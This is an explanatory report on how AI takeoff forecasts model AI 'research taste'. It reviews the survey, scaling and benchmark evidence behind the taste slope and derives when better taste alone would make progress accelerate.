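Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE, which builds on it, track the share of tasks that AI can do. In a model of this kind, choosing experiments is one of the tasks. Once AI can do all of them, the share stays at 100% even if AI becomes a much better judge of experiments than any human. Any further gains have to come from another part of the model, such as a larger supply of AI labour.

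Kokotajlo and Lifland note that neither model's developers claim to predict well what happens near or after full automation. Davidson's 2023 report nevertheless gives a 65% chance of an explosion driven by software alone, with a typical gain of two to three orders of magnitude in effective compute. GATE produces a slower takeoff. Its software research depends on how much of the world's output goes into it, so better software doesn't directly speed up the next improvement. By default, it also limits software efficiency to 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

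Later work still relies on automation and gives taste no separate role. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years.

Kwa built METR's February 2026 model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores later taste. In the model, if AI has automated a share f of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work therefore doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

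Kwa assumes that the share follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. His formulas then imply that

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/E₁)^v

where E₁ is the effective compute of an AI that can do half the work. Once most work is automated, effective labour therefore grows as a power of effective compute, as taste does in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's range for v runs from 0.24 to 0.67, so the exponent is at least about as large as the median taste slope. But additional labour has steeply diminishing returns. In the middle of his ranges, a tenfold increase in effective compute raises research effort by about 19% through automation. In the AI Futures Model, it raises taste by 77%, and research effort rises in proportion.

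Across the parameter ranges in Kwa's model, automation raises research effort with an exponent of at most 0.23, while the diminishing-returns exponent β is at least 0.3. Progress therefore always slows down if the supply of people and chips is fixed. Kwa still expects 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because the supply of chips keeps growing. He presents the model as a forecast of timelines only, and says that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

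Cunningham and colleagues also treat a lack of taste as a possible bottleneck. If AI can do only part of the research process, a shortage of human researchers could slow the rest. They think AI might become very good at improving whatever a benchmark measures while remaining weak at taste. Benchmark progress could then accelerate without producing the breakthroughs that broader abilities require.

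A dispute over *AI 2027* centred on whether to treat taste as a task or as a multiplier. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, is named after the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. AI research also involves collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and the essay argues that speeding up research 2,000-fold requires speeding up almost all of this work. Kokotajlo and Lifland had argued that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, regardless of how fast the other parts go. An AI that did nothing to speed up coding could still more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments.

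The critic replied that progress isn't simply implementation multiplied by choice of experiments, but later conceded that the Amdahl objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do far more than choose and run experiments. The multiplication argument is sound for progress that comes from experiments, but weaker where progress depends on something else, such as data that people have to collect.

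In the same discussion, one of the forecast's authors called research taste "relatively domain-general", while agreeing that expertise helps. If expertise matters a lot, an AI entering a new area of research would have to see results there before it could choose well. None of these forecasts separates general taste from expertise.

| Forecast | What plays the part of taste | What makes it grow | Does accumulated experience enter? |
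|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, for comparison | Value per experiment relative to a median researcher | Effective compute | No |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Part of the assumed uplifts of 25, 250 and 2,000 | Total research effort, which brings the next milestone | Only in the reasoning behind the first human-only time |
| Lifland's prototype, 2024 | Number of random experiments a team considers before choosing | Nothing | No |
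| Davidson and Houlden | Additional parallel workers | AI capability, through better software | No |
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | No separate variable; choosing experiments is one task to automate | The share of tasks automated | No |
| METR, February 2026 | No separate variable; early taste is part of coding, and later taste is left out | The share of tasks automated, through effective compute | No |
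| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Part of the elasticity of research effort to AI capability | AI capability | Only as data in general, with no stock of experimental results |

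## What data stand behind the taste numbers?

The AI Futures Model describes AI taste with three numbers: the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's, the taste of an Automated Coder, and the taste slope. Its developers say that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Researchers have begun to test AI judgement directly, but none of their tests measures how much value an AI gets from each experiment.

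### How much better is the best researcher?

The figure of 3.7 for the best researcher in a thousand comes mostly from opinion surveys. The survey behind *AI 2027* produced a similar figure, 3.25. If AIs move up the human range at the same speed in either case, using 3.25 instead of 3.7 lowers the taste slope only from 0.25 to 0.22. A bigger worry is whether people can estimate the ratio at all, because they have to separate a researcher's judgement from that researcher's chips, engineers and luck, which also affect how valuable the experiments turn out to be.

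The developers used a survey with 12 respondents to check the model's assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. They compared the gain per standard deviation over two ranges, from the 90th percentile to the top and from the median to the top. If the assumption is right, the ratio of the two gains is 1.

Suppose a respondent thinks the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times as good as the median. The model then implies that a researcher at the 90th percentile, 1.28 standard deviations above the median, is 1.72 times as good as the median. If the respondent also answers 1.72, the ratio is 1. If the respondent answers 2.2, more of the difference between the best researcher and the median lies below the 90th percentile, and the ratio falls to 0.68.

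The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if "top" means the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. Both are close to 1, which supports the exponential form within the human range. The developers advise treating the result with great caution. With 12 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, so the survey does not rule out a curve that flattens or steepens towards the top.

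The meaning of "top" affects the slope of the curve but hardly changes its shape. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 100 is about 2.3. If respondents who gave a ratio of 3.7 were picturing the best of 100, each standard deviation would multiply taste by about 1.75 instead of 1.53. The taste slope would then rise from 0.248 to 0.33, above the diminishing-returns exponent of 0.315, so better taste alone would make progress accelerate.

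### How good is an Automated Coder's taste?

In the December 2025 model, the Automated Coder's taste depends on a very uncertain time horizon. Lifland estimates that an AI needs a horizon of about 130 years of human work to do all of a project's coding. Kwa thought even three years was far more than necessary for coding to stop being the bottleneck. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough, or whether it would take a hundred years. He also noted that the people who attempted METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who attempted shorter ones, which makes it harder to compare humans with AIs.

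No data support the next step, the guess about taste that made Kokotajlo uneasy. He would have preferred to extrapolate from studies, repeated every six months or so, of how much AI speeds up coding. But he acknowledged that forecasters would still have to predict when AIs start to improve a project's research taste noticeably. A good record of coding speed-ups would only give that guess a better starting point.

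If the developers overestimate the Automated Coder's taste by one standard deviation, AIs need 5.5 times as much effective compute as the model predicts (about 2.5 more doublings) to reach any later level of taste. This could delay a takeoff considerably, but it would leave the slope unchanged.

### How fast did AIs cross the human range?

No long record of AI research taste exists, so the developers based the slope on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other metrics. If AIs went from the median person to the best in a thousand at some task while effective compute rose a hundredfold, they would have climbed 3.1 standard deviations in 6.6 doublings, or 0.47 per doubling. The developers' median estimate for taste is about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling, or 1.35 per tenfold increase in effective compute.

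AIs have crossed the human range at very different speeds. According to AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence about AI progress, chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a much faster case. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, so Anthropic's models went from just below that level to far above it in less than a year.

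These two histories aren't directly comparable. The 50 years of chess start with a beginner, whereas the median researcher at an AI company is already an expert. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is. Calculating a rate per doubling from either history also requires an estimate of how much effective compute grew over that period.

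*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes that conversion for several metrics. It is separate from the AI Futures Project's estimate, but it shows how much the answer depends on the metric.

The essay compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, depending on the exam, and had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The essay also compares OpenAI's reasoning models on Codeforces programming contests and the AIME, a mathematics competition. On both, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. Each had roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as the model before it.

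The table converts these results into gains per tenfold increase in effective compute. The last column gives the taste slope, assuming that taste improves at the same rate and that the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times as good as the median.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold effective compute | Implied taste slope |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (US college entrance), reading and mathematics | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
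| GRE (graduate school entrance), quantitative | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| GRE, verbal | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| AP calculus (advanced high school course) | 1.3 to 1.9 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Codeforces and AIME | about 1 | 0.18 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing AI | 2 to 4 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.37 to 1.10 |

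Redwood Research settles on about 1.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a slope of 0.22, a little below the AI Futures Model's 0.248. This close agreement offers limited reassurance because the highest exam figure is about four times the lowest, even though all five exams involve the same two models answering written questions. Redwood also assumes that part of the tenfold gain goes into running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, so its figure doesn't only measure how much better each AI gets.

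The highest figures in the table are also the least secure. The brain-size figure extends the weak correlation between brain volume and IQ to a brain ten times as large. The AlphaGo Zero figure comes mostly from a single training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the system went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, while the total computation used in training grew less than threefold. Comparing two moments within one run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and the original AlphaGo probably crossed the human range more slowly.

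Search made a big difference too. AlphaGo Zero examines many possible continuations before it moves, and without this search the gain might be closer to one standard deviation per tenfold increase. An AI choosing experiments can also think for longer, but it can't look ahead nearly as reliably, because it has no set of rules for working out how an experiment will turn out.

These rates may not carry over to taste for other reasons too. Exam questions have known answers and a game of Go ends with a winner, so developers can train an AI on huge numbers of attempts and correct it each time. But someone usually has to run an experiment to learn whether it was worth running. Historical records also over-represent tasks that AIs mastered quickly. A full crossing time exists only for tasks at which AIs have already overtaken the best humans, so the record leaves out the tasks at which they haven't,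 unless forecasters allow for them.

One standard deviation on an exam may not equal one on the taste scale, because exam scores come from a broad population, while the taste scale describes variation among researchers whom AI companies have already selected. If those researchers vary only half as much in the underlying ability, one standard deviation on an exam equals two on the taste scale, and the implied slope doubles. The essay acknowledges mixing the two kinds of population, but says this probably matters little compared with its other sources of error.

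It also suggests a way to avoid exams. Once AIs can do AI research, forecasters could measure how long they took to cross the gap between a company's median researcher and its best, correcting for any speed-up the AIs themselves caused. If crossing it took two years at the old pace of progress, another five years at that pace should take AIs 2.5 times that gap beyond the best researcher. This method would at least measure the right skill, but most of the data would arrive only shortly before a takeoff began.

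### Do AIs agree with researchers about good proposals?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff to emerge within a year, and thought that disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters. Kwa, however, wrote that someone really needed to test AI research taste and that this had become possible.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and suggested questions that might have prompted it. Baig and colleagues discarded the unsuitable questions, wrote some of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response to the final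 45 questions.

They then recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Guessing would produce about that rate, but the rate would be the same if each researcher picked the better proposal 62% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, but stayed around chance for less confident ones.

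Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and tractability, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. The low agreement is also a reason for caution about the 3.7 ratio, because people who often disagree about which proposals are good may find it hard to say how much better one colleague's choices are than another's.

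To get a clearer set of answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Anthropic estimates that experts score 77% on these pairs of proposals. The estimate covers 85 pairs and uses scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference counted as correct. Anthropic also gives a more conventional figure of 83%, based on the only 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The people whose preferences counted as correct had discussed the proposals with a colleague. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models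 do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

Of the 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models' scores, which went as low as 41%, were all too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the true margin is wider because some proposals appear in several pairs. Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will score high by luck. If all 19 had firm opinions unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the odds that at least one would reach 60% would be close to even.

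Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning is better evidence that it has some skill. It scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. When it rated one proposal at a time instead of comparing two, its score rose similarly, from 46% to 58%. Both versions of the test used the same 92 pairs, so the two results aren't independent. No other model improved with more reasoning in both versions, which suggests that extra reasoning helps only models that already have some relevant judgement.

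Examples of the researchers' past judgements helped some models and not others. When Baig and colleagues added examples to the scoring instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54%, but Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. This is weak evidence about whether AIs can learn taste from experience, because the examples contained opinions about proposals, not the results of carrying them out.

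Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one, accuracy rose by 17 points. A better prompt might therefore raise scores without improving research judgement, which would distort a trend across models.

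Because 18 of the 19 models score near chance, TASTE can't yet show how fast AI judgement is improving. If later models score clearly above 50%, the test could track their progress towards agreement with experts, but not much beyond that. An AI with better taste than the experts would disagree with them when they were wrong, and TASTE would count each of those disagreements as a mistake. The AI Futures Model uses the slope mostly beyond the human range, where this test would stop working.

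### Can AIs tell which papers will matter?

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, instead of expert opinion. The rationale is that an idea many others quickly pick up has probably helped the field.

The researchers collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model summarised each paper's main idea without its results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking using Elo, the chess rating system. A model's taste score was the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

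Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did about equally badly with all three prompts. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods, but these sections often discuss the results, so this was no longer a real prediction. The creators treat 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and conclude that the tested models fall short of it.

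The similarly poor results of stronger and weaker models are only weak evidence that the taste slope is near zero. With 38 papers, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction, which could hide a modest improvement from one model to the next. Leaving out papers with fewer than 20 citations also removed many of the failures, which should have been the easiest to tell apart from the successes.

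The creators also had no human scores for comparison, which they recognise as a key weakness. A model could do badly because it lacks taste or because nobody can predict citations from a short summary. Citations also depend on the authors' reputations, the topic and the timing. They measure the value of a whole paper, whether it took two experiments or two hundred.

A reader of *TastyBench* proposed asking models to predict the next step in a line of research. For example, a model that finished training just after a defence against attacks on AI systems was published could propose ways to beat it, and judges could compare its proposals with the attack that eventually worked. The creators replied that this treats the path researchers happened to take as the best one. A model might also have seen the later paper in training, which is hard to check. For example, a commenter on *Can frontier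 models autocomplete safety research* objected that one of its charts showed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper from that December.

### Do AIs choose better next steps than researchers?

Anthropic built its test from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

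Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. A 13-point gap on 129 moments is just about large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the clearest sign in any of these tests that newer models have better judgement.

Mythos Preview's 64% win rate comes from moments Anthropic deliberately chose because its researchers had gone wrong, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions beat those steps only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, it would win more than half the time overall only if researchers chose poorly at more than two thirds of such moments.

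The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own. Knowing how a session ended helps the judge recognise a bad decision, but it can only estimate what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. The decisions were also small, such as where to look next for the cause of a crash. A model could improve steadily at such decisions and still be poor at choosing a research direction, where Anthropic says large gaps between Claude and people remain.

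In another project that Anthropic describes, AI agents designed every experiment in a study of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The study measured how much of the gap they could close between the weaker model's own result and the stronger model's result after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

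This project comes closer to measuring research effort than a test of preferences does, since the agents had to produce results. But they may have won mainly by running far more experiments. Comparing their taste with the two researchers' would require knowing how many experiments each side ran and how much each one contributed.

### From test scores to a taste slope

Of the tests so far, the one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* has the answer key closest to the AI Futures Model's definition of taste, because its answers came from running experiments. But its system's score of 63.6% measures only how often the system was right, while taste depends on how much value the system's choices add. The same accuracy can add a little value or a lot, depending on how many experiments an AI can choose from.

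Suppose that the values of experiments follow the lognormal distribution from the discussion of Lifland's prototype, and that a judge sees the logarithm of each value with some random error. A judge with a large error picks the better of two experiments 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did with proposals, while one with a smaller error does so 77% of the time, like the experts. The table shows how much value each judge gets compared with choosing at random.

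| Accuracy on pairs | Choosing from 2 experiments | Choosing from 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.17 | 2.6 |
| 77% | 1.40 | 8.9 |

The better judge gets only 20% more value than the weaker one when choosing between two experiments, but more than three times as much when choosing from a thousand, because a small advantage in each comparison adds up over a long list. An AI that can write thousands of proposals in a day is much closer to the second case, provided its errors are random. If it makes the same mistake about every proposal of a certain kind, a longer list helps much less.

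Suppose AIs improved from 60% to 77% while their effective compute rose tenfold. The taste slope would be 0.08 if they chose between two experiments at a time and 0.53 if they chose from a thousand. The AI Futures Model's median of 0.248 lies between these values, and so does 0.315, the point at which better taste alone would make progress accelerate. Even with a much larger and more accurate version of TASTE, researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the slope is above or below 0.315 unless they also measured how much the chosen experiments were worth.

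## How strongly does projected acceleration depend on how fast taste improves?

In the AI Futures Model, better taste alone makes progress accelerate if the taste slope is above 0.315. The median slope of 0.248 is a little below this threshold, so a modest change in the slope, which is poorly measured, can determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

### When better taste alone is enough

The developers use the term taste-only singularity for doublings of uplift that keep getting faster through better taste alone. To find out when this happens, suppose that AIs already do all the research and that experiment throughput and training compute stay fixed. Effective compute then rises only when software efficiency (S) rises, so an AI's taste is proportional to S^m. Research effort is too, because throughput is constant. Putting this into the model's law for software progress gives

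dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × S^m

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if m is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if m is smaller. At the median settings the exponent is −0.067, so by the time software efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate has fallen by 14%. With fixed taste it would have fallen by 52%, so improving taste cancels most of the diminishing returns.

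The doubling ratio (b) expresses the same result in terms of time. It is the length of one doubling of uplift divided by the length of the one before. When only taste changes, uplift is proportional to taste, so it doubles each time S rises by a factor of 2^(1/m). The time this takes is proportional to S^(β−m), where S is the level at the start of the doubling. Each doubling starts from a level 2^(1/m) times as high as the last one did, so its length changes by a factor of (2^(1/m))^(β−m), or

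b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With β at 0.315 and m at 0.248, b is about 1.21, which matches the developers' statement that each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before.

The table shows what happens at other slopes. Software efficiency initially grows at the same rate in every row, set so that the first doubling of uplift takes one year in the median case. The table leaves out the ceiling on taste.

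| Taste slope | b | First doubling of uplift | Five doublings (a 32-fold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.186 (25% lower) | 1.62 | 1.6 years | 25 years |
| 0.248 (median) | 1.21 | 1 year | 7.5 years |
| 0.315 (27% higher, the threshold) | 1 | 0.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.496 (twice the median) | 0.78 | 0.4 years | 1.3 years |

A higher slope shortens the first doubling, because that doubling takes a smaller improvement in software, and it also makes each later doubling shorter relative to the one before. Over five doublings, raising the slope from just below the 0.315 threshold to just above it changes the total time very little, but the difference grows with every further doubling.

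If b stayed below 1, uplift would become infinite in a finite time. In the last row of the table, this would happen after about 1.8 years, although a real project would reach the ceiling on taste first. The formula always gives a b above 0.5, because even if discoveries didn't get any harder, doubling an AI's taste would only halve the time needed for the next doubling. The developers consider this minimum a limitation of the model, but it still allows very fast takeoffs. At a constant b of 0.5, uplift would become infinite in twice the time the first doubling took.

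The value of b depends only on the ratio of β to m, so an error in β can distort it as much as an error in the slope. If β were 21% lower, the median case would be at the threshold without any change in taste. The developers consider their estimate of β fairly aggressive, meaning that it already favours a fast takeoff.

### How likely is a taste-only singularity?

In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, each doubling of uplift is faster than the one before. In 17%, b is below 0.7, which makes the acceleration at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. These percentages describe Lifland's uncertainty about the parameters. Redwood Research's examples imply slopes from less than 0.1 to more than 1, so someone else could reasonably draw a very different percentage from the same evidence.

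Fast takeoffs are more common in simulations where coding is automated early. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b as low as that of *AI 2027*, about twice the overall share. This is partly because the developers deliberately linked how fast coding improves to how fast taste improves. Some parameters also increase the effects of automation both before and after the superhuman coder milestone. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if coding takes longer to automate, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

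In August 2026, the developers raised some of their taste estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the increase to a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his median estimate of how fast AIs move through the human range of research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the developers' scale. He also raised his estimate of the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4. The same test influenced Halstead's estimates, which are 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo left his at 3 and 4.

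We can estimate how these changes affect b if the earlier value of 2.1 corresponds to the December slope of 0.248 and everyone uses a β of 0.315.

| Forecaster | Implied taste slope | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, three people who work on the same model disagree about whether a taste-only singularity is more likely than not, even though their slopes differ by less than a third. The spread in the historical evidence is much larger. The new test may not settle the matter either. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on tasks with verifiable answers, but it did no better than guessing on TASTE.

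The *AI 2027* team and its critics discussed the idea before the current model existed. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, which states it informally, suggests that the best researchers have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, depending on the field. In the AI Futures Model, they have only 2.2 times as much. If the larger figure were right and AIs moved through the human range at the same speed, the taste slope would be about 0.75 and b would be 0.67. But the tenfold figure is a guess about professional researchers in general, and AI companies hire selectively, so their staff probably differ less in taste.

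The same argument also relies on the observation that the best researchers have nearly the same genes, brain size and experience as those at the 90th percentile. If such small differences produce large differences in taste, AIs that differ from humans much more could have far better taste still. This is a reason to expect a high ceiling, but it is weaker evidence about the slope, because it leaves open how much effective compute an AI would need for each improvement.

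### Why *AI 2027* had a faster takeoff

Instead of a taste slope, the April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* uses the returns parameter r, here the number of doublings of uplift for each doubling of total research. The equivalent in the AI Futures Model is m/β, or 0.79 at the December medians, because β doublings of the research stock lead to m doublings of taste. The doubling ratio is therefore

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

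The value of r in *AI 2027* follows from its milestones. Between the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Superintelligent AI Researcher, uplift rises tenfold while total research rises from 15 to 34 years' worth, so r is about 2.8. From there to superintelligence, uplift rises another eightfold while total research rises to 129 years' worth, so r is about 1.56. The corresponding values of b are 0.64 and 0.78, which the developers summarize as 0.7.

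In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an r of about 4 for the earlier gap, between a median researcher and the best one. Closing that gap would make progress five times as fast. If humans needed ten years to close it instead of the assumed five, r would be about 2.3. The strength of the acceleration in *AI 2027* therefore depended heavily on a guess about how long humans would take to close the gap, which nobody has done.

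The developers think most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from how quickly AIs improve at taste, a conclusion they reach by elimination. In the new model, b depends on β and on the two estimates behind the taste slope, which are the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's and the speed at which AIs move through the human range. The ratio has changed little since Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it for *AI 2027*. The new value of β favours a fast takeoff, so it can't explain why the new model is slower.

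*AI 2027* only implied this speed, but it can be calculated. With the new model's β, a b of about 0.7 requires a taste slope of 0.63. AIs would have to improve by about 3.4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, compared with the 1.35 the developers inferred from history. Of the examples Redwood Research collected, only AlphaGo Zero and the extrapolation from human brain size are consistent with a rate that high. At a slope of 0.63, the five doublings that take 7.5 years in the median case would take about ten months.

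The developers' explanation is plausible, but it compares an explicit estimate with one that nobody made at the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland might have assumed unusually fast improvement in taste, or unusually weak diminishing returns, without distinguishing between them.

### What else determines the length of takeoff

The developers published a basic sensitivity analysis for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. According to Kwa's notes on it, this time is very sensitive to how quickly AIs climb the range of human taste. He also listed six other parameters that could stretch it to more than six and a half years:

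- how far beyond the best human researcher an AI must go before it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024, which helps set the pace of progress in the model;
- how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's;
- how much research would slow down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments;
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour;
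- how good an Automated Coder's taste is.

Three of the seven parameters, including the one for climbing the human range, concern taste directly. The first item on the list affects how far AIs have to progress rather than how fast they do it. An AI can be an outstanding AI researcher without being an outstanding lawyer or biologist, and the developers describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

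In METR's simpler timelines model, too, the date of 99% automation depends most on diminishing returns (β) and on how quickly automation advances as effective compute rises. The other parameters have modest effects.

Kwa accidentally found another influence on the length of takeoff when he changed a parameter for how difficult each successive doubling of the coding time horizon is. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. This puzzled him, because time horizons are supposed to matter only until coding is automated. One of the developers suspected that the change lengthened takeoff by delaying its start. To check, he postponed the Automated Coder to around the beginning of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times.

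A later start makes takeoff slower because the supply of chips is growing more slowly by then. On AXRP, Lifland said he expects growth in both computing power and human labour to slow a lot in the 2030s. The developer later added that the change might also affect how coding automation proceeds after the milestone, but thought compute growth probably mattered more. So two takeoffs with the same taste slope can differ in length by more than a year because one begins later.

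### Fast takeoff without a taste-only singularity

The derivation of b holds chips and throughput fixed, but both can grow in the full model. The median simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, even though fewer than half the simulations have a taste-only singularity. The simulations range from takeoffs that last months to explosions that stall until the project gets more chips.

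More chips improve both taste and throughput. In the earlier examples, ten times as much computing power raised an AI's taste by 77% and let a project complete 2.6 times as many experiments. Together these gains multiply research effort by about 4.6 before software improves. Growth from added chips comes from outside the feedback loop, so it continues even when better taste can't sustain acceleration by itself.

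The developers note that leaving out growth in computing power raised the probabilities of both very fast and very slow takeoffs in *AI 2027*'s forecast. In the new model, only 17% of simulations have a value of b as low as in *AI 2027*, but 38% reach superintelligence as quickly as the older forecast's median takeoff. (The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity is also 38%, but that is a separate result.) The developers' brief investigation suggested that growth in computing power was the main reason for the gap between 17% and 38%.

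Better coding can help too. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* notes that gains in taste combine with gains in speed, coordination and the number of AI copies, so progress could accelerate even if taste alone isn't enough. If throughput is proportional to S^c, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(m+c−β), so progress accelerates only if m + c > β. At the December medians, c has to exceed 0.067, so each tenfold improvement in software has to raise throughput by at least 17%.

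That threshold is easy to pass while AIs are still taking over coding, but hard to pass once the supply of chips limits experiments. Automating coding can therefore push a project past it only temporarily.

The August revision corrected an assumption that had made takeoff too fast. In the equations above, every software improvement immediately gives the AIs better taste. In practice, a company has to train a new model before its AI researchers benefit from a better training method. Suppose training takes three months and the AIs discover enough in one month to double their taste. The company's AIs keep their old taste for the next three months, while the new model trains. As uplift doubles more quickly, this delay takes up a larger share of each cycle. The revision simulated training runs, which slowed takeoff somewhat under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings and made very fast takeoffs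 less likely.

### Why the forecasters expect a faster takeoff than their model does

Kokotajlo and Lifland both adjusted the December model's results towards a faster takeoff. With Lifland's settings, the model projected about five years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's adjusted median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
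|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

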